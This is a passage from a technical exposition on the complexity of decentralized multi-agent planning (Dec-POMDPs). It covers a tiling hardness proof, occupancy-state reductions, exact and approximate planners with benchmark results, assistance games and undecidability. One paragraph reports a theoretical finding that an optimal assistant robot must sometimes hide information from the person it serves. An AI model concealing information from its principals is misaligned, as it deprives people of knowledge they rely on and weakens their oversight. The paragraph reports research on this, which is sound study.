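| Generate | $2\log n + 1$ | The environment draws the other digits at random and shows each agent its own address. The state keeps only the digits picked for checking. | Agent 1 gets 1010, which is cell (1, 1). Agent 2 gets 0110, which is cell (2, 1). |
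| Query | 1 | Each agent names a tile, and the state stores both. | Agent 1 names tile 0, agent 2 names tile 1. |
| Echo | $2\log n$ | Each agent repeats its address digit by digit. A mistake in a checked digit costs 1. | Both repeat their addresses correctly. |
| Test | 1 | The team loses 1 if the tiles break a rule for the two echoed cells. | The cells are side by side and the tiles differ, so the team loses nothing. |

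The steps add up to $4\log n + 4$, which is 12 for the 4-by-4 board and 44 for the board with about a million cells. So few steps are enough because an address contains only the digits of a column and a row, and each digit takes one step to generate and one to echo.

During the echo phase, the environment can determine how the two cells are related without storing their addresses, using a small automaton that reads one digit from each agent at a time. Two addresses are equal if the automaton finds no differing digits. To check whether agent 2's column is one higher than agent 1's, it applies the rule for adding 1 in binary. Starting from the lowest digit, any 1s before the first 0 become 0s, that 0 becomes a 1, and the remaining digits stay the same. In the example, the column digits 10 become 01, and the row digits are equal. The number of states needed grows only polynomially with the number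 of digits.

The construction is jointly observed throughout, because the two agents' observations together make up the whole state. Both agents see the phase, the current digit's position and what the automaton has found so far. Agent 1 also sees its own latest address digit, the tile it named and the digit picked from agent 2's address. Agent 2 sees the corresponding items on its side. The full addresses are not part of the state and exist only in the agents' memories, which is why joint observation doesn't make the problem easy.

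### Why neither agent can cheat

Every reward is 0 or −1, and the threshold $K$ is 0, so the team reaches the threshold only if it receives no reward of −1 in any run with positive probability.

If a valid tiling exists, the agents can agree on it in advance, name the tile it assigns to their cell and repeat their addresses correctly. This policy has value 0. The difficulty of finding the tiling doesn't matter, because the question is only whether such a policy exists.

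The harder part is to show that no policy reaches 0 when there is no valid tiling. There are two obvious ways to cheat.

An agent could lie about its cell to make the two agents seem far apart, which would leave the environment no rule to test. But the agent doesn't know which of its digits the environment will check. On the 4-by-4 board each address has four digits, so the first false digit has a 1 in 4 chance of being the checked one. On the million-cell board the chance is 1 in 20. On both boards, the expected total falls below 0. The partner does know which digit will be checked and could try to signal it with a deliberate mistake in its own echo. But the partner doesn't know its own checked digit, so whichever agent makes the first false echo risks a penalty.

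The agents could also answer from different tilings, or change their answers depending on the one digit they see of their partner's address. In the example, agent 1 knows that agent 2's second digit is 1 while its own is 0, so it knows their cells differ. Agent 2 sees that agent 1's third digit is 1, like its own, so they might have the same cell. Bernstein and colleagues call a query "dangerous" for an agent in agent 2's position.

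When both agents get the same cell, any dangerous query agent 1 can face there can occur together with any dangerous query agent 2 can face there. The two answers must match for every such pair, or the team loses 1 in some run. So both agents must answer all dangerous queries about a cell with the same tile. Together, these answers define one tiling of the whole board.

This tiling must also obey the rules. Two adjacent cells share a row or a column, so their addresses share at least one digit. In some runs, the environment picks a shared digit from both addresses, and the query is dangerous for both agents. Both then answer from the common tiling, and the test phase checks the pair. If the pair broke a rule, the team would lose 1. A policy with a value of 0 therefore exists only if there is a valid tiling.

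### Approximate plans

The tiling proof gives little evidence that finding a near-optimal policy is hard, because a nearly valid tiling loses very little. In the 2000 version, a team whose tiling breaks one rule between two neighboring cells loses 1 with probability $1/n^4$. This is 1/256 on the 4-by-4 board and about one in a trillion on the million-cell board. On the larger board, a planner that can be off by 0.001 couldn't tell such a team from a perfect one. The hardness proof for POMDPs has a similar weakness, since it guarantees a loss of only $(1/2)^{p/2}$ when a formula with $p$ variables is false.

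In *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003), Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein found that approximation cannot lower some complexity bounds. Goldman and Zilberstein, in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Agents* (2003), describe the result as showing that even approximating the optimal solution of a Dec-MDP "remains NEXP".

Rabinovich and colleagues represent agents as the provers in a multi-prover interactive protocol, where provers who can't talk to each other try to convince a verifier with limited computing power that a statement is true. Theorists had already shown that one prover can convince the verifier of the true answers to exactly the questions in PSPACE, while two provers can do so for exactly those in NEXP. Moving from a POMDP to a Dec-POMDP brings the same increase in complexity. These protocols are useful for studying approximation because the verifier accepts true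 statements with high probability and false ones with low probability, which leaves a wide gap between the two cases.

Approximation is hard for some single-agent problems too. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) considers policies that use only the current observation, or the current observation and the time. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method always gets within a fixed fraction of the best such policy.

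### What the worst case implies in practice

NEXP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time method that solves every Dec-POMDP, but it doesn't determine how long a particular problem takes. In the 2000 version, Bernstein and colleagues wrote that solving Dec-POMDPs exactly most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. In the 2002 version, they made the more cautious claim that it takes more than exponential time if EXP and NEXP differ.

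The tiling team is unusual because it may need a million separate answers, with no shortcut for computing them. Most robots don't face anything like this. The box-pushing robots, for example, did well by reacting only to what they currently saw. But the puzzle has only two agents, noise-free observations and a short horizon, so none of these makes planning easy in general. Allen and Zilberstein's *Complexity of Decentralized Control* uses a modified version of the puzzle to show that giving each agent its own part of the reward doesn't make planning easy either.

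Exact planners have improved by searching more selectively. Koops (2025) builds on the exact search of Szer and colleagues, in which the number of branches at a single node can be doubly exponential. Koops's version takes smaller steps, which keeps the number of branches at each node constant. The number of complete policies stays the same, so the gain depends on how many the planner can rule out early.

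Other planners don't guarantee the best policy. Seuken (2012) reports in *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* that methods with a fixed limit on memory do "surprisingly well" on problems with long horizons. The improved method's complexity grows polynomially with the number of observations, while the earlier version's grew exponentially. These results are encouraging for problems that resemble the benchmarks, but near-optimal policies are also hard to compute, so a fast method can't guarantee one for every Dec-POMDP.

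Garrido-Merchán points out that hardness results for planning also limit what agents can achieve, however much data they have. Even if they eventually learn the probabilities and rewards precisely by trial and error, they still have to find a good joint policy.

A planner also cannot expect to translate the team's problem efficiently into a POMDP of similar size and use a single-agent method. Garrido-Merchán notes that a polynomial-time translation of this kind would make PSPACE, EXP and NEXP the same class. Exact translations exist, but in general they have to produce a much larger problem unless these classes are the same.

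## Rewriting the team's problem as a single-agent problem

A Dec-POMDP can be rewritten as a single-agent problem by treating the planner as the agent. The planner works before the run and never learns what the agents see. But it knows which rules it has given them, so it can compute how likely each combination of state and histories will be at every step. Oliehoek and Amato trace this idea to 1973 work by the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen. Researchers in artificial intelligence and control engineering later rediscovered it.

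### Choosing rules instead of actions

At step $t$, the planner chooses a decision rule $\delta_{i,t}$ for each agent $i$. The rule maps every observation history the agent may have at that step to an action. A joint decision rule $\delta_t$ lists one rule per agent, and a joint policy is a sequence of joint decision rules, one for each step.

In the tiger problem, the agents have heard nothing at the first step, so each agent's rule is a single action and there are nine joint rules. At the second step, each agent's rule needs one action for "heard left" and one for "heard right", which gives 3² = 9 rules per agent and 81 joint rules. Multiplying 9 by 81 gives the 729 joint policies for two steps.

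The planner could base each choice on the full list of rules it has chosen so far, but that would amount to trying every joint policy. A shorter summary is enough. The occupancy state $\sigma_t$ gives the probability of each state $s$ together with each list $\bar{o}$ of all agents' observation histories:

$$\sigma_t(s,\bar{o}) = \Pr(s_t = s,\ \bar{o}_t = \bar{o} \mid b_0, \delta_0,\dots,\delta_{t-1})$$

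After both tiger agents have listened once, it has eight entries:

| What the agents heard | Tiger left | Tiger right |
|---|---|---|
| Both left | 0.36125 | 0.01125 |
| Agent 1 left, agent 2 right | 0.06375 | 0.06375 |
| Agent 1 right, agent 2 left | 0.06375 | 0.06375 |
| Both right | 0.01125 | 0.36125 |

The first entry, for example, is 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.85. In general, the planner gets the next occupancy state from the current one and the joint rule. If $(\bar{o},o)$ is the list $\bar{o}$ with the new observations $o$ appended, then

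$$\sigma_{t+1}\big(s',(\bar{o},o)\big) = \sum_s \Pr\big(s',o \mid s,\delta_t(\bar{o})\big)\,\sigma_t(s,\bar{o})$$

Unlike the belief update for a single agent, this update doesn't divide by the probability of the observation, because the planner observes nothing and keeps every possibility in the sum. The planner's problem is therefore deterministic, since a given occupancy state and joint rule always lead to the same next occupancy state.

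The expected reward also depends only on the occupancy state and the joint rule. The planner can therefore work backwards as in an MDP. Write $U(\sigma,\delta)$ for the updated occupancy state and set $V_h = 0$. Then

$$V_t(\sigma) = \max_{\delta}\Big[\sum_{s,\bar{o}} \sigma(s,\bar{o})\,R\big(s,\delta(\bar{o})\big) + V_{t+1}\big(U(\sigma,\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Different rules can lead to the same occupancy state, which reduces the planner's work. In the tiger problem, the other eight joint actions at the first step all open at least one door. This puts the tiger behind a random door and makes the sounds random, so all eight lead to an occupancy state with 1/8 in every entry. The planner therefore has to compare the 81 joint rules for only two occupancy states, which takes 162 evaluations instead of 729. Listening is the best rule for both states and earns the same reward in each, so the first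 choice affects only the first reward. Listening is also the best first choice.

Oliehoek and Amato write the planner's problem as what they call a non-observable MDP, a POMDP with a single, blank observation. Each state pairs a Dec-POMDP state with a list of histories, and each action is a joint decision rule. The occupancy state is the belief in this POMDP.

| | Single agent with a POMDP | Planner for a Dec-POMDP |
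|---|---|---|
| Summary of the past | belief over states | occupancy state, over states and all agents' histories |
| Who computes it, and when | the agent, during the run | the planner, before the run |
| Choice at each step | an action | a joint decision rule |
| Next summary | depends on the observation | fixed by the rule |
| Solution | a map from beliefs to actions | a sequence of joint rules |
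| Value function | piecewise linear and convex | piecewise linear and convex |

The agents themselves never need the occupancy state. During the run, each looks up its own history in the rule for the current step.

### Why the value function has straight pieces

At the last step, the expected reward of a fixed joint rule is a sum of rewards weighted by the entries of the occupancy state, so it is a linear function of the occupancy state. For example, the tiger agents' expected reward at the second step is −12.175 if each trusts its own sound. The value is the highest of 81 such linear functions, one for each joint rule, so its graph consists of flat pieces that form a convex surface.

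One can see the pieces by varying a single number. Suppose both agents know that the tiger is on the left with probability $p$, then listen once and act once. When $p$ is at least one half, only three of the 81 joint rules are ever needed for the second of these steps:

| Probability $p$ | Best joint rule | Value of the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.585 | both listen | −2 |
| 0.585 to 0.868 | each opens the right door after hearing left, and listens otherwise | 45.025$p$ − 28.325 |
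| above 0.868 | both open the right door whatever they hear | 70$p$ − 50 |

The same rules, with left and right exchanged, apply to the lower half. Convexity means that extra information shared by the whole team cannot lower the value. At $p = 0.5$ the last step is worth −2, but if both agents were told where the tiger was, it would be worth 20.

Earlier steps work the same way. Suppose the value at step $t+1$ is the maximum of $\sigma' \cdot v$ over a finite set of vectors $v$. For a fixed joint rule, the next occupancy state $\sigma'$ is a linear function of the current one, so each $v$ translates into a vector for step $t$:

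$$g_{\delta,v}(s,\bar{o}) = \sum_{s',o} \Pr\big(s',o \mid s,\delta(\bar{o})\big)\, v\big(s',(\bar{o},o)\big)$$

If $R_\delta$ is the vector of rewards under the rule $\delta$, then

$$V_t(\sigma) = \max_{\delta,\,v}\ \sigma \cdot (R_\delta + g_{\delta,v})$$

This is again a maximum of finitely many linear functions.

The shape is useful because a vector computed for one occupancy state also gives a lower bound on the value at all the others. The bound holds because the vector is the true value of some plan. Many POMDP methods rely on this property, and *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, by Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues, adapts one of them to teams. Its planner keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value. Starting from the first step, it repeatedly picks the joint rule with the best upper bound and moves to the next occupancy state. It tightens the upper bound on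 the way forward and the lower bound on the way back, and stops when the two are close enough at the start.

### Where the exponential cost has gone

The translation makes the problem look like a POMDP, but a huge one:

| Step of the tiger problem | Entries in the belief of a single agent | Entries in the occupancy state | Joint decision rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Second | 2 | 8 | 81 |
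| Third | 2 | 32 | 6,561 |
| Fourth | 2 | 128 | 43,046,721 |
| Tenth | 2 | 524,288 | about 4 × 10⁴⁸⁸ |

The occupancy state grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of joint rules grows doubly exponentially. The resulting POMDP is therefore exponentially larger than the original description, so the translation doesn't make Dec-POMDPs as easy to solve as POMDPs. Picking the best rule at a single step is also hard, because the planner can't separately choose the best response to each combination of sounds, as a controller that heard both agents' sounds could.

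Planners can reduce computation by merging histories. Dibangoye and colleagues treat two histories of one agent as equivalent if they imply the same probabilities for the state and the other agents' histories. In the tiger problem, for example, hearing "left, right" in two rounds of listening is equivalent to hearing "right, left". Each agent then has three groups of histories instead of four histories, which leaves 27² = 729 joint rules at the third step instead of 6,561. This merging never lowers the best achievable value. Planners can also keep only the most recent observations, which reduces computation more but may lose some reward.

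The number of joint actions also grows with the number of agents. Twelve interchangeable agents with two actions each have 4,096 joint actions, but only 13 different counts of how many agents take the first action. According to Karabulut and Braun, an earlier model used such counts for both observations and actions. This made the rewards and probabilities compact but increased the number of policies, because policies had to respond to counts. Karabulut and Braun avoid this increase by counting how many agents follow each policy. Their planner builds longer policies from shorter ones and drops any policy that others always match or beat. They show that, for a fixed number of groups of interchangeable agents, the size of the model, the computation needed to evaluate a policy and the number of joint policies all grow polynomially with the size of the team.

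### Exact search

Multi-agent A\*, the exact search of Szer and colleagues, builds policies forward from the first step, always extending the unfinished policy with the highest optimistic estimate of its value. In its original form, each extension adds a complete joint rule for the next step, so a policy for the first two steps of the tiger problem has 6,561 extensions.

In *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A\* for Dec-POMDPs*, Koops, Jansen and colleagues changed both the extensions and the estimates. Their search chooses an action for one history of one agent at a time, so a three-step policy for the tiger problem takes 14 choices with three options each.

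A good estimate should be optimistic by as little as possible. Earlier searches often assumed that the agents would share all their observations, or see the state. In the two-step tiger problem, these assumptions give estimates of 10.815 and 40, far above the true value of −4. The newer estimate is computed by assuming that the agents share only what they observed in the first few steps, then running the same kind of search on the shorter Dec-POMDP that remains. This works well for the tiger problem because early sounds stop mattering once a door has opened.

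Koops (2024), in *A\* Algorithms for Dec-POMDPs*, compares the longest horizons that this search and an older exact search could solve within 30 minutes and 16 GB of memory:

| Problem | Older exact search | Newer exact search | Time for the longest horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 6 steps | 12 steps | 659 seconds |
| Box pushing | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 seconds |
| Mars rovers | 4 steps | 9 steps | 122 seconds |
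| Meeting on a 3-by-3 grid | 5 steps | 6 steps | 10 seconds |
| Recycling robots | 80 steps | 1,500 steps | 112 seconds |

The recycling robots problem is easy because it is a Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations. Each robot's histories fall into at most two groups per step, one for each battery level. The robots on the 3-by-3 grid have the same independence but nine possible positions each, and the search reaches only six steps.

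### Good policies for long horizons

For longer runs, most planners produce a good policy that may not be the best. In *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) let each agent act on only its last few observations, usually two or three. They also limit how many unfinished policies the search may extend and discard those that have made too little progress.

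To judge the result, they compute an upper bound on any policy's value by solving an easier problem in which the agents learn the true state every few steps. Over 100 steps of box pushing, their policy has a value of 2,433.5 and the bound is 2,453.4. Koops later lowered the bound to 2,437.5, so the policy is within 0.2% of the optimum. The three most careful settings together took 401 seconds, while three faster ones took 9 seconds and reached a value of 2,431.4. The bounds are less informative for other problems, such as the 100-step tiger problem, where the policy's value is 170.9 and the bound is 206.4.

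Another way to save time is to choose the agents' rules one after the other. Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, prove that the planner can still find an optimal plan this way, even though the agents act at the same moment. This saves time because once one agent's rule is fixed, the planner can choose the other agent's best action for each history separately. At the second step of the tiger problem, agent 2 has nine possible rules. For each of them, the planner needs six comparisons to find agent 1's best actions for its two histories, so it makes 54 comparisons instead of 81. The saving grows quickly with longer histories. The time needed to improve the value at one occupancy state becomes polynomial in the size of that state, though that size can still grow exponentially with the horizon. The planner also has to make more choices in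 sequence, one per agent at every step.

Peralez and colleagues ran the same learning algorithm with both kinds of choice for up to an hour. Over 100 steps of box pushing, it scored 2,366 when choosing one rule at a time and 1,895 when choosing joint rules. Two standard methods in which each agent learns separately scored only 600 and 560. On the Mars rover problem, the version that chose joint rules ran out of time.

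The limited-memory method of Sinha and colleagues, from 2026, does not search over histories at all. Each agent has a few memory states, and its policy maps its current observation and memory state to an action and a new memory state. The planner improves one agent's policy at a time, which takes time polynomial in the size of the model and the memory. Such a method can get stuck, as in this one-step game where both agents receive the reward in the table:

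| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 2 | −10 |
| Agent plays B | −10 | 6 |

If the partner currently plays A with probability 0.9, A earns 0.8 on average and B earns −8.4. The agent chooses A, the partner then does the same, and the team ends up with 2 instead of 6. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by temporarily replacing the expected reward with a risk-seeking measure that gives high rewards more weight:

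$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X}\big]$$

With $\lambda = 1$, A scores about 1.9 and B about 3.7, so the agent switches to B. The planner gradually reduces $\lambda$ to zero, at which point the measure is the ordinary expected reward again. It also changes each policy only partway at every update, so that it doesn't rule out actions too early. Over 100 steps of box pushing, the full method earned 2,352 with two memory states per agent, and no version that lacked either of these two features earned more than 772.

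The table compares the three approaches over 100 steps. For Sinha and colleagues, it gives the best result with up to four memory states.

| Problem | Koops | Peralez and colleagues | Sinha and colleagues | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 170.91 | 170.91 | 152.04 | 206.44 |
| Box pushing | 2,433.5 | 2,366.2 | 2,421.3 | 2,437.5 |
| Mars rovers | 234.1 | 255.2 | 253.9 | 264.9 |
| Recycling robots | 308.79 | 308.79 | 308.79 | 308.79 |

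No method is best on every problem. Limiting memory reduces the reward only slightly, except in the tiger problem. On the recycling robots problem, Sinha and colleagues planned for up to 2,000 steps and came within 0.4 of the reward of 6,154.9 from the search with recent observations.

The long tiger runs are less demanding than they look because the team can string short plans together and add up their values. The best three-step policy earns 5.19 and treats left and right alike, so an agent that then forgets everything is back where it started, with the tiger equally likely to be behind either door. Koops's exact values for 9 and 12 steps, 15.57 and 20.76, are three and four times the three-step value. The team can also earn 170.91 over 100 steps by following the three-step plan 32 times and then the four-step plan once.

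This also gives a simple check on the planners. Over 20 steps, running the three-step plan five times and Koops's optimal five-step plan (worth 7.03) once earns 32.98. That is more than any of the three approaches found: Koops reports 29.12, Peralez and colleagues 30.37, and Sinha and colleagues 31.58.

### When only the starting state is uncertain

Much larger problems become manageable if nothing is random after the start. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) studies teams for which each state and joint action lead to exactly one next state and one joint observation. In one of its tests, two robots travel to their goals on a grid where some roads may be blocked. A robot learns whether a road is open when it reaches one end. It also sees where its partner goes, which can reveal what the partner has found.

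Their planner fixes the policies of all agents but one, finds that agent's best response, then moves on to the next agent. The fixed policies are finite-state controllers, which have a limited number of memory states. Finding each best response is a single-agent problem without randomness. It is easier than an ordinary POMDP because each observation either rules out some possible states or leaves them all as they were, and the number of possible states never grows.

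On a 5-by-5 grid with 14 uncertain roads, the problem has 25² × 2¹⁴, or about 10 million, states. You et al. report an average discounted return of 873 after about 28 minutes of planning. An earlier planner that also improves one agent at a time, but doesn't take advantage of the problem's lack of randomness, reached 531 in about 69 minutes. Two methods that learn by trial and error reached 456 and 253 after 10,000 training episodes. The original multi-agent A\* ran out of memory even on a 3-by-3 grid with about 2,600 states and a horizon of 10.

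The lack of randomness limits the size of the occupancy state. Once the joint policy is fixed, each starting state produces one list of histories, so at most 2¹⁴ = 16,384 entries are above zero. But the planner still has an enormous number of joint rules to choose from. You et al. avoid that choice by accepting a joint policy that no agent can improve alone, even if it isn't the best.

### When the agents share some information

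So far, the planner has known nothing about what happens during the run. If all agents see some of the same things, the team can use this common information to choose better rules during the run. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2013) develops this method using an imaginary coordinator that sees only the common information. At each step, the coordinator gives every agent a rule that maps the agent's private information to an action.

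The coordinator faces a POMDP. The coordinator's belief is a probability distribution over the state and the agents' private information, given the common information. The team doesn't need an actual coordinator during the run, because every agent has the common information and can work out the coordinator's choice itself.

With no common information, the coordinator is the planner described earlier, and its belief is the occupancy state. If all information is common, the agents have no private information, so the rules reduce to joint actions and the coordinator solves the pooled problem.

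The three-step tiger problem is an intermediate case when each agent learns its partner's sounds one step late. Before the last action, both agents know both first sounds, and each privately knows its own second sound. If both first sounds were "left", the common probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.97, which is above the threshold of 0.868, so both agents should open the right door whatever they have just heard. If the first sounds differed, the common probability is 0.5 and both should listen. The coordinator has to compare 81 joint rules for each of the four combinations of first sounds, or 324 in all. A planner without common information has 6,561 joint rules to compare at that step.

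The saving depends on how much information the agents share. Sinha and colleagues point out that many teams have no common information and that planners have applied the method only to small problems.

### A person who knows the goal and a robot that doesn't

In an assistance game, the two agents share almost everything. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced this model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to describe a robot that helps a person without knowing what the person wants. Its tuple is $\langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$:

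- $S$ is the set of world states, which both can see.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions of the person and the robot. Each sees what the other does.
- $T$ gives the probability of the next state for each state and pair of actions.
- $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters. The person knows the true parameter $\theta$, and the robot doesn't.
- $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ is the reward, which both receive.
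- $P_0$ is the distribution of the starting state and $\theta$.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

This is a Dec-POMDP whose state is the pair $(s,\theta)$. It passes the joint test because the person's observation identifies that state, but it fails the individual test because the robot's observation doesn't.

The only private information is $\theta$, and it never changes. The coordinator therefore chooses an action for the robot and a rule $\delta^H: \Theta \to A^H$ that gives the person an action for each possible $\theta$. When the person acts, the coordinator removes every $\theta$ for which the rule prescribed a different action and rescales the rest:

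$$b'(\theta) \propto \begin{cases} b(\theta) & \text{if } \delta^H(\theta) = a^H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The robot can compute this belief too, since it has seen everything the coordinator has. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this reduction to prove that in some optimal pair of policies, the robot's policy depends only on the current state and its belief about $\theta$, and the person's policy depends only on these and $\theta$ itself. The resulting POMDP has $|S| \times |\Theta|$ states, however long the game lasts.

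The single-agent problem has a larger set of actions. With three human actions, four possible rewards and two robot actions, the game has 3 × 2 = 6 joint actions. The coordinator chooses from 3⁴ = 81 rules for the person and two actions for the robot, or 162 combinations. With ten possible rewards, it would have 118,098. The growth is now exponential in the number of possible rewards instead of the number of steps. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update for Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik et al., 2018) removes most of the extra computation. Since the person knows everything, the planner can fix the robot's plan and find the person's best action for each $\theta$ separately.

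An example from the 2016 paper shows why the person's rule matters. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. For simplicity, suppose $\theta$ is 0.2, 0.47, 0.53 or 0.8 with equal probability.

A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips whenever $\theta$ is above 0.5. Seeing this, the robot would consider 0.53 and 0.8 equally likely and make 90 paperclips. The team would earn 61.18 on average, including the cases where the person prefers staples. The average rises to 62.3 if the person instead makes one of each when $\theta$ is 0.47 or 0.53. When $\theta$ is 0.53, this lowers the value of the person's own work from 1.06 to 1, but it leads the robot to make 50 of each, which raises the value of the robot's work from 47.7 to 50.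 The person's best strategy therefore involves acting partly to inform the robot, and a robot that assumed the person's actions simply showed what the person likes would misread them.

### When the state is partly hidden too

The method still works if the person and the robot receive the same imperfect observations of the world, but the coordinator's belief then covers the state as well as $\theta$. The person's private information is still only $\theta$, so the set of rules stays the same.

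Private observations make the problem much harder. The robot and the person may each have seen something the other hasn't, so the coordinator's rules have to cover each agent's private history, which grows with every step. Even if there is only one possible reward, and so nothing to learn about the person's goals, the problem includes every two-agent Dec-POMDP as a special case, so planning is NEXP-hard again.

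The robot's best behavior can also change. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons et al., 2024) proves that the best robot must sometimes hide information from the person. This can happen even if the person acts optimally and the robot has an otherwise equivalent action that hides nothing, because the robot's choice between the two can tell the person something the robot knows. The paper also finds that if the person considers only the immediate results of each decision, the robot may need to hide information to learn what the person wants. That reason disappears if the person can tell the robot their preferences directly.

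## A shared radio channel: why the number of steps is usually fixed

Two radio stations share a channel that can carry one message at a time. If both transmit in the same step, their messages collide and neither gets through. Each station has to decide when to send without knowing whether the other has anything to send. Robots that have to meet are done once they have met, but new messages keep arriving at the stations, so the problem has no natural end that would determine how many steps to plan for.

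Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, list this problem, the multi-access broadcast channel, among three that researchers in the field use widely. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, planned for a small version:

- $D = \{1,2\}$, the two stations.
- $S$ records which stations have a message waiting. Each station has a buffer with room for one message. Two buffers give four combinations, but the paper counts five states and does not list them.
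- $A_i$ = {send, wait} for each station.
- $T$: a message that gets through leaves its buffer, which fills again by the next step with probability 0.9 for station 1 and 0.1 for station 2. After a collision, both messages stay where they are.
- $R$: 1 if a message gets through, 0 otherwise.
- $\Omega_i$ = {collision, no collision} for each station.
- $O$: the observations are noisy. The paper does not give the error rate.
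- $h = 4$.
- $b_0$: both buffers start full.

The best joint policy gets 3.89 messages through on average. If an empty buffer has the same chance of filling at every step, a fixed schedule is enough to reach this value. Station 1 sends first, then station 2, then station 1 twice. The first two messages are certain to get through. While station 2 is sending, station 1's buffer gets a second chance to fill, so the third message gets through with probability 0.99. The fourth gets through with probability 0.9, so the expected total is 1 + 1 + 0.99 + 0.9 = 3.89.

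### Working backwards from the last step

Bernstein and colleagues found the optimal policy by dynamic programming, starting from the end of the run:

1. List each agent's policies for the last step. Here these are "send" and "wait".
2. Build every policy that is one step longer. It consists of a first action and, for each observation, one of the policies already on the list.
3. Compute the value of each new policy for every state and every policy of the partner.
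4. Remove a policy if, whatever the agent believes about the state and its partner's policy, some other policy does at least as well. Removing one agent's policies can make more of the partner's policies removable, so the planner alternates between the agents until it can remove no more.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the policies cover the whole horizon, then pick the pair with the highest value for the starting distribution.

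At least one optimal pair always remains. Removing policies can save a lot of memory. A station has 32,768 policies for four steps, so a planner that never removes any must store values for about a billion pairs in each state. On a machine with 2 gigabytes of memory, such a planner finished three steps, while the dynamic program finished four and kept about 1% of the policies.

The method needs a last step because that is the only step where an action's value is just its immediate reward. A finite horizon also keeps each list of policies finite, so the planner is certain to finish, though it may take a very long time because the problem is NEXP-complete. The total reward is always finite too, so the planner can count every message equally, however late it gets through.

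### Totals and averages over an endless run

Suppose the stations never stop. If station 1 sends at every step, 0.9 messages get through per step on average. Giving station 2 one step in every 29, by which time its buffer is full with probability 0.95, raises the average to about 0.905. But both schedules get infinitely many messages through, so we can't compare them by their totals.

The long-run average reward per step is a natural measure for a radio channel, but it is unaffected by any finite stretch of the run. Two stations that collide for the first million steps and then follow the better schedule have the same average as two that follow it from the start.

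An endless run also gives each agent infinitely many possible histories, so a planner can no longer write a policy as a table with one action per history.

### A question no algorithm can always answer

Without a last step, planning is undecidable, which means no algorithm gives the right answer for every input. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this for POMDPs. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* cites their result as the reason a finite horizon is the natural setting for exact guarantees.

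The proof uses probabilistic automata, which have finitely many states and read a word one letter at a time. After each letter, the automaton moves to a random state, with probabilities that depend on the letter. It accepts the word if it finishes in an accepting state. Fijalkow (2017), in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*, points out that this is a POMDP in which the agent observes nothing. The letters are the agent's actions, and a word is its plan.

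Fijalkow recounts a short proof that no algorithm can always decide whether some word reaches a given probability of acceptance. The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, which logicians already knew was undecidable. The input is a list of pairs of binary strings. The question is whether one can choose a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, so that the first strings joined together equal the second strings joined together. With the pairs (0, 01) and (11, 1), taking the first pair and then the second gives 011 on both sides.

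The next step is to turn strings into probabilities. An automaton reads a string and, at each digit, stops with probability 1/2. It accepts if the digit it stopped at is a 1. It therefore accepts 011 with probability 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, which is the binary fraction 0.011. Different strings give different probabilities unless they differ only in the number of zeros at the end, and a small adjustment handles that case.

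A larger automaton reads a sequence of pairs. With probability 1/2 it processes the first strings and accepts with their probability $x$. Otherwise it processes the second strings, which have probability $y$, and reverses the verdict. Its total probability of acceptance is

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-y)$$

This equals 1/2 exactly when $x = y$, meaning that the two sides match. A final automaton runs this one alongside a version that accepts with probability $1-p$, and accepts only if both do. Its acceptance probability is therefore $p(1-p)$, which reaches 1/4 only at $p = 1/2$. In the example, the first pair alone gives $p = 0.375$ and a product of 0.234, while both pairs in order give 0.5 and 0.25. No algorithm can always tell whether some word reaches 1/4, because such an algorithm would solve Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable.

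Adding a "stop" action turns this into a planning problem. The action gives a reward of 1 in an accepting state and 0 elsewhere, and no rewards follow it. A plan's expected total reward is then the probability that the automaton accepts the plan's word.

Small changes to the rewards extend the result to other criteria. If "stop" in an accepting state gives a reward of 1 at every later step instead of once, the average reward per step equals the probability of acceptance. For discounted rewards, let "stop" give a reward of 1 in an accepting state and −1 elsewhere. Stopping after $t$ letters is then worth $\gamma^t(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of acceptance. Since $\gamma^t$ is positive, the best plan is worth more than 0 exactly when some word has a probability of acceptance above 1/2. Fijalkow notes that whether such a word exists is undecidable too. It is also undecidable whether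 an agent can avoid certain bad states forever with at least a given probability.

All of this also applies to Dec-POMDPs, because a POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent. When there is no last step, even jointly observed problems with two agents are undecidable, because a POMDP can be given a second agent that sees the whole state but has only one action, as in the 2000 version of the tiling proof. If every agent sees the state, the problem stays easy.

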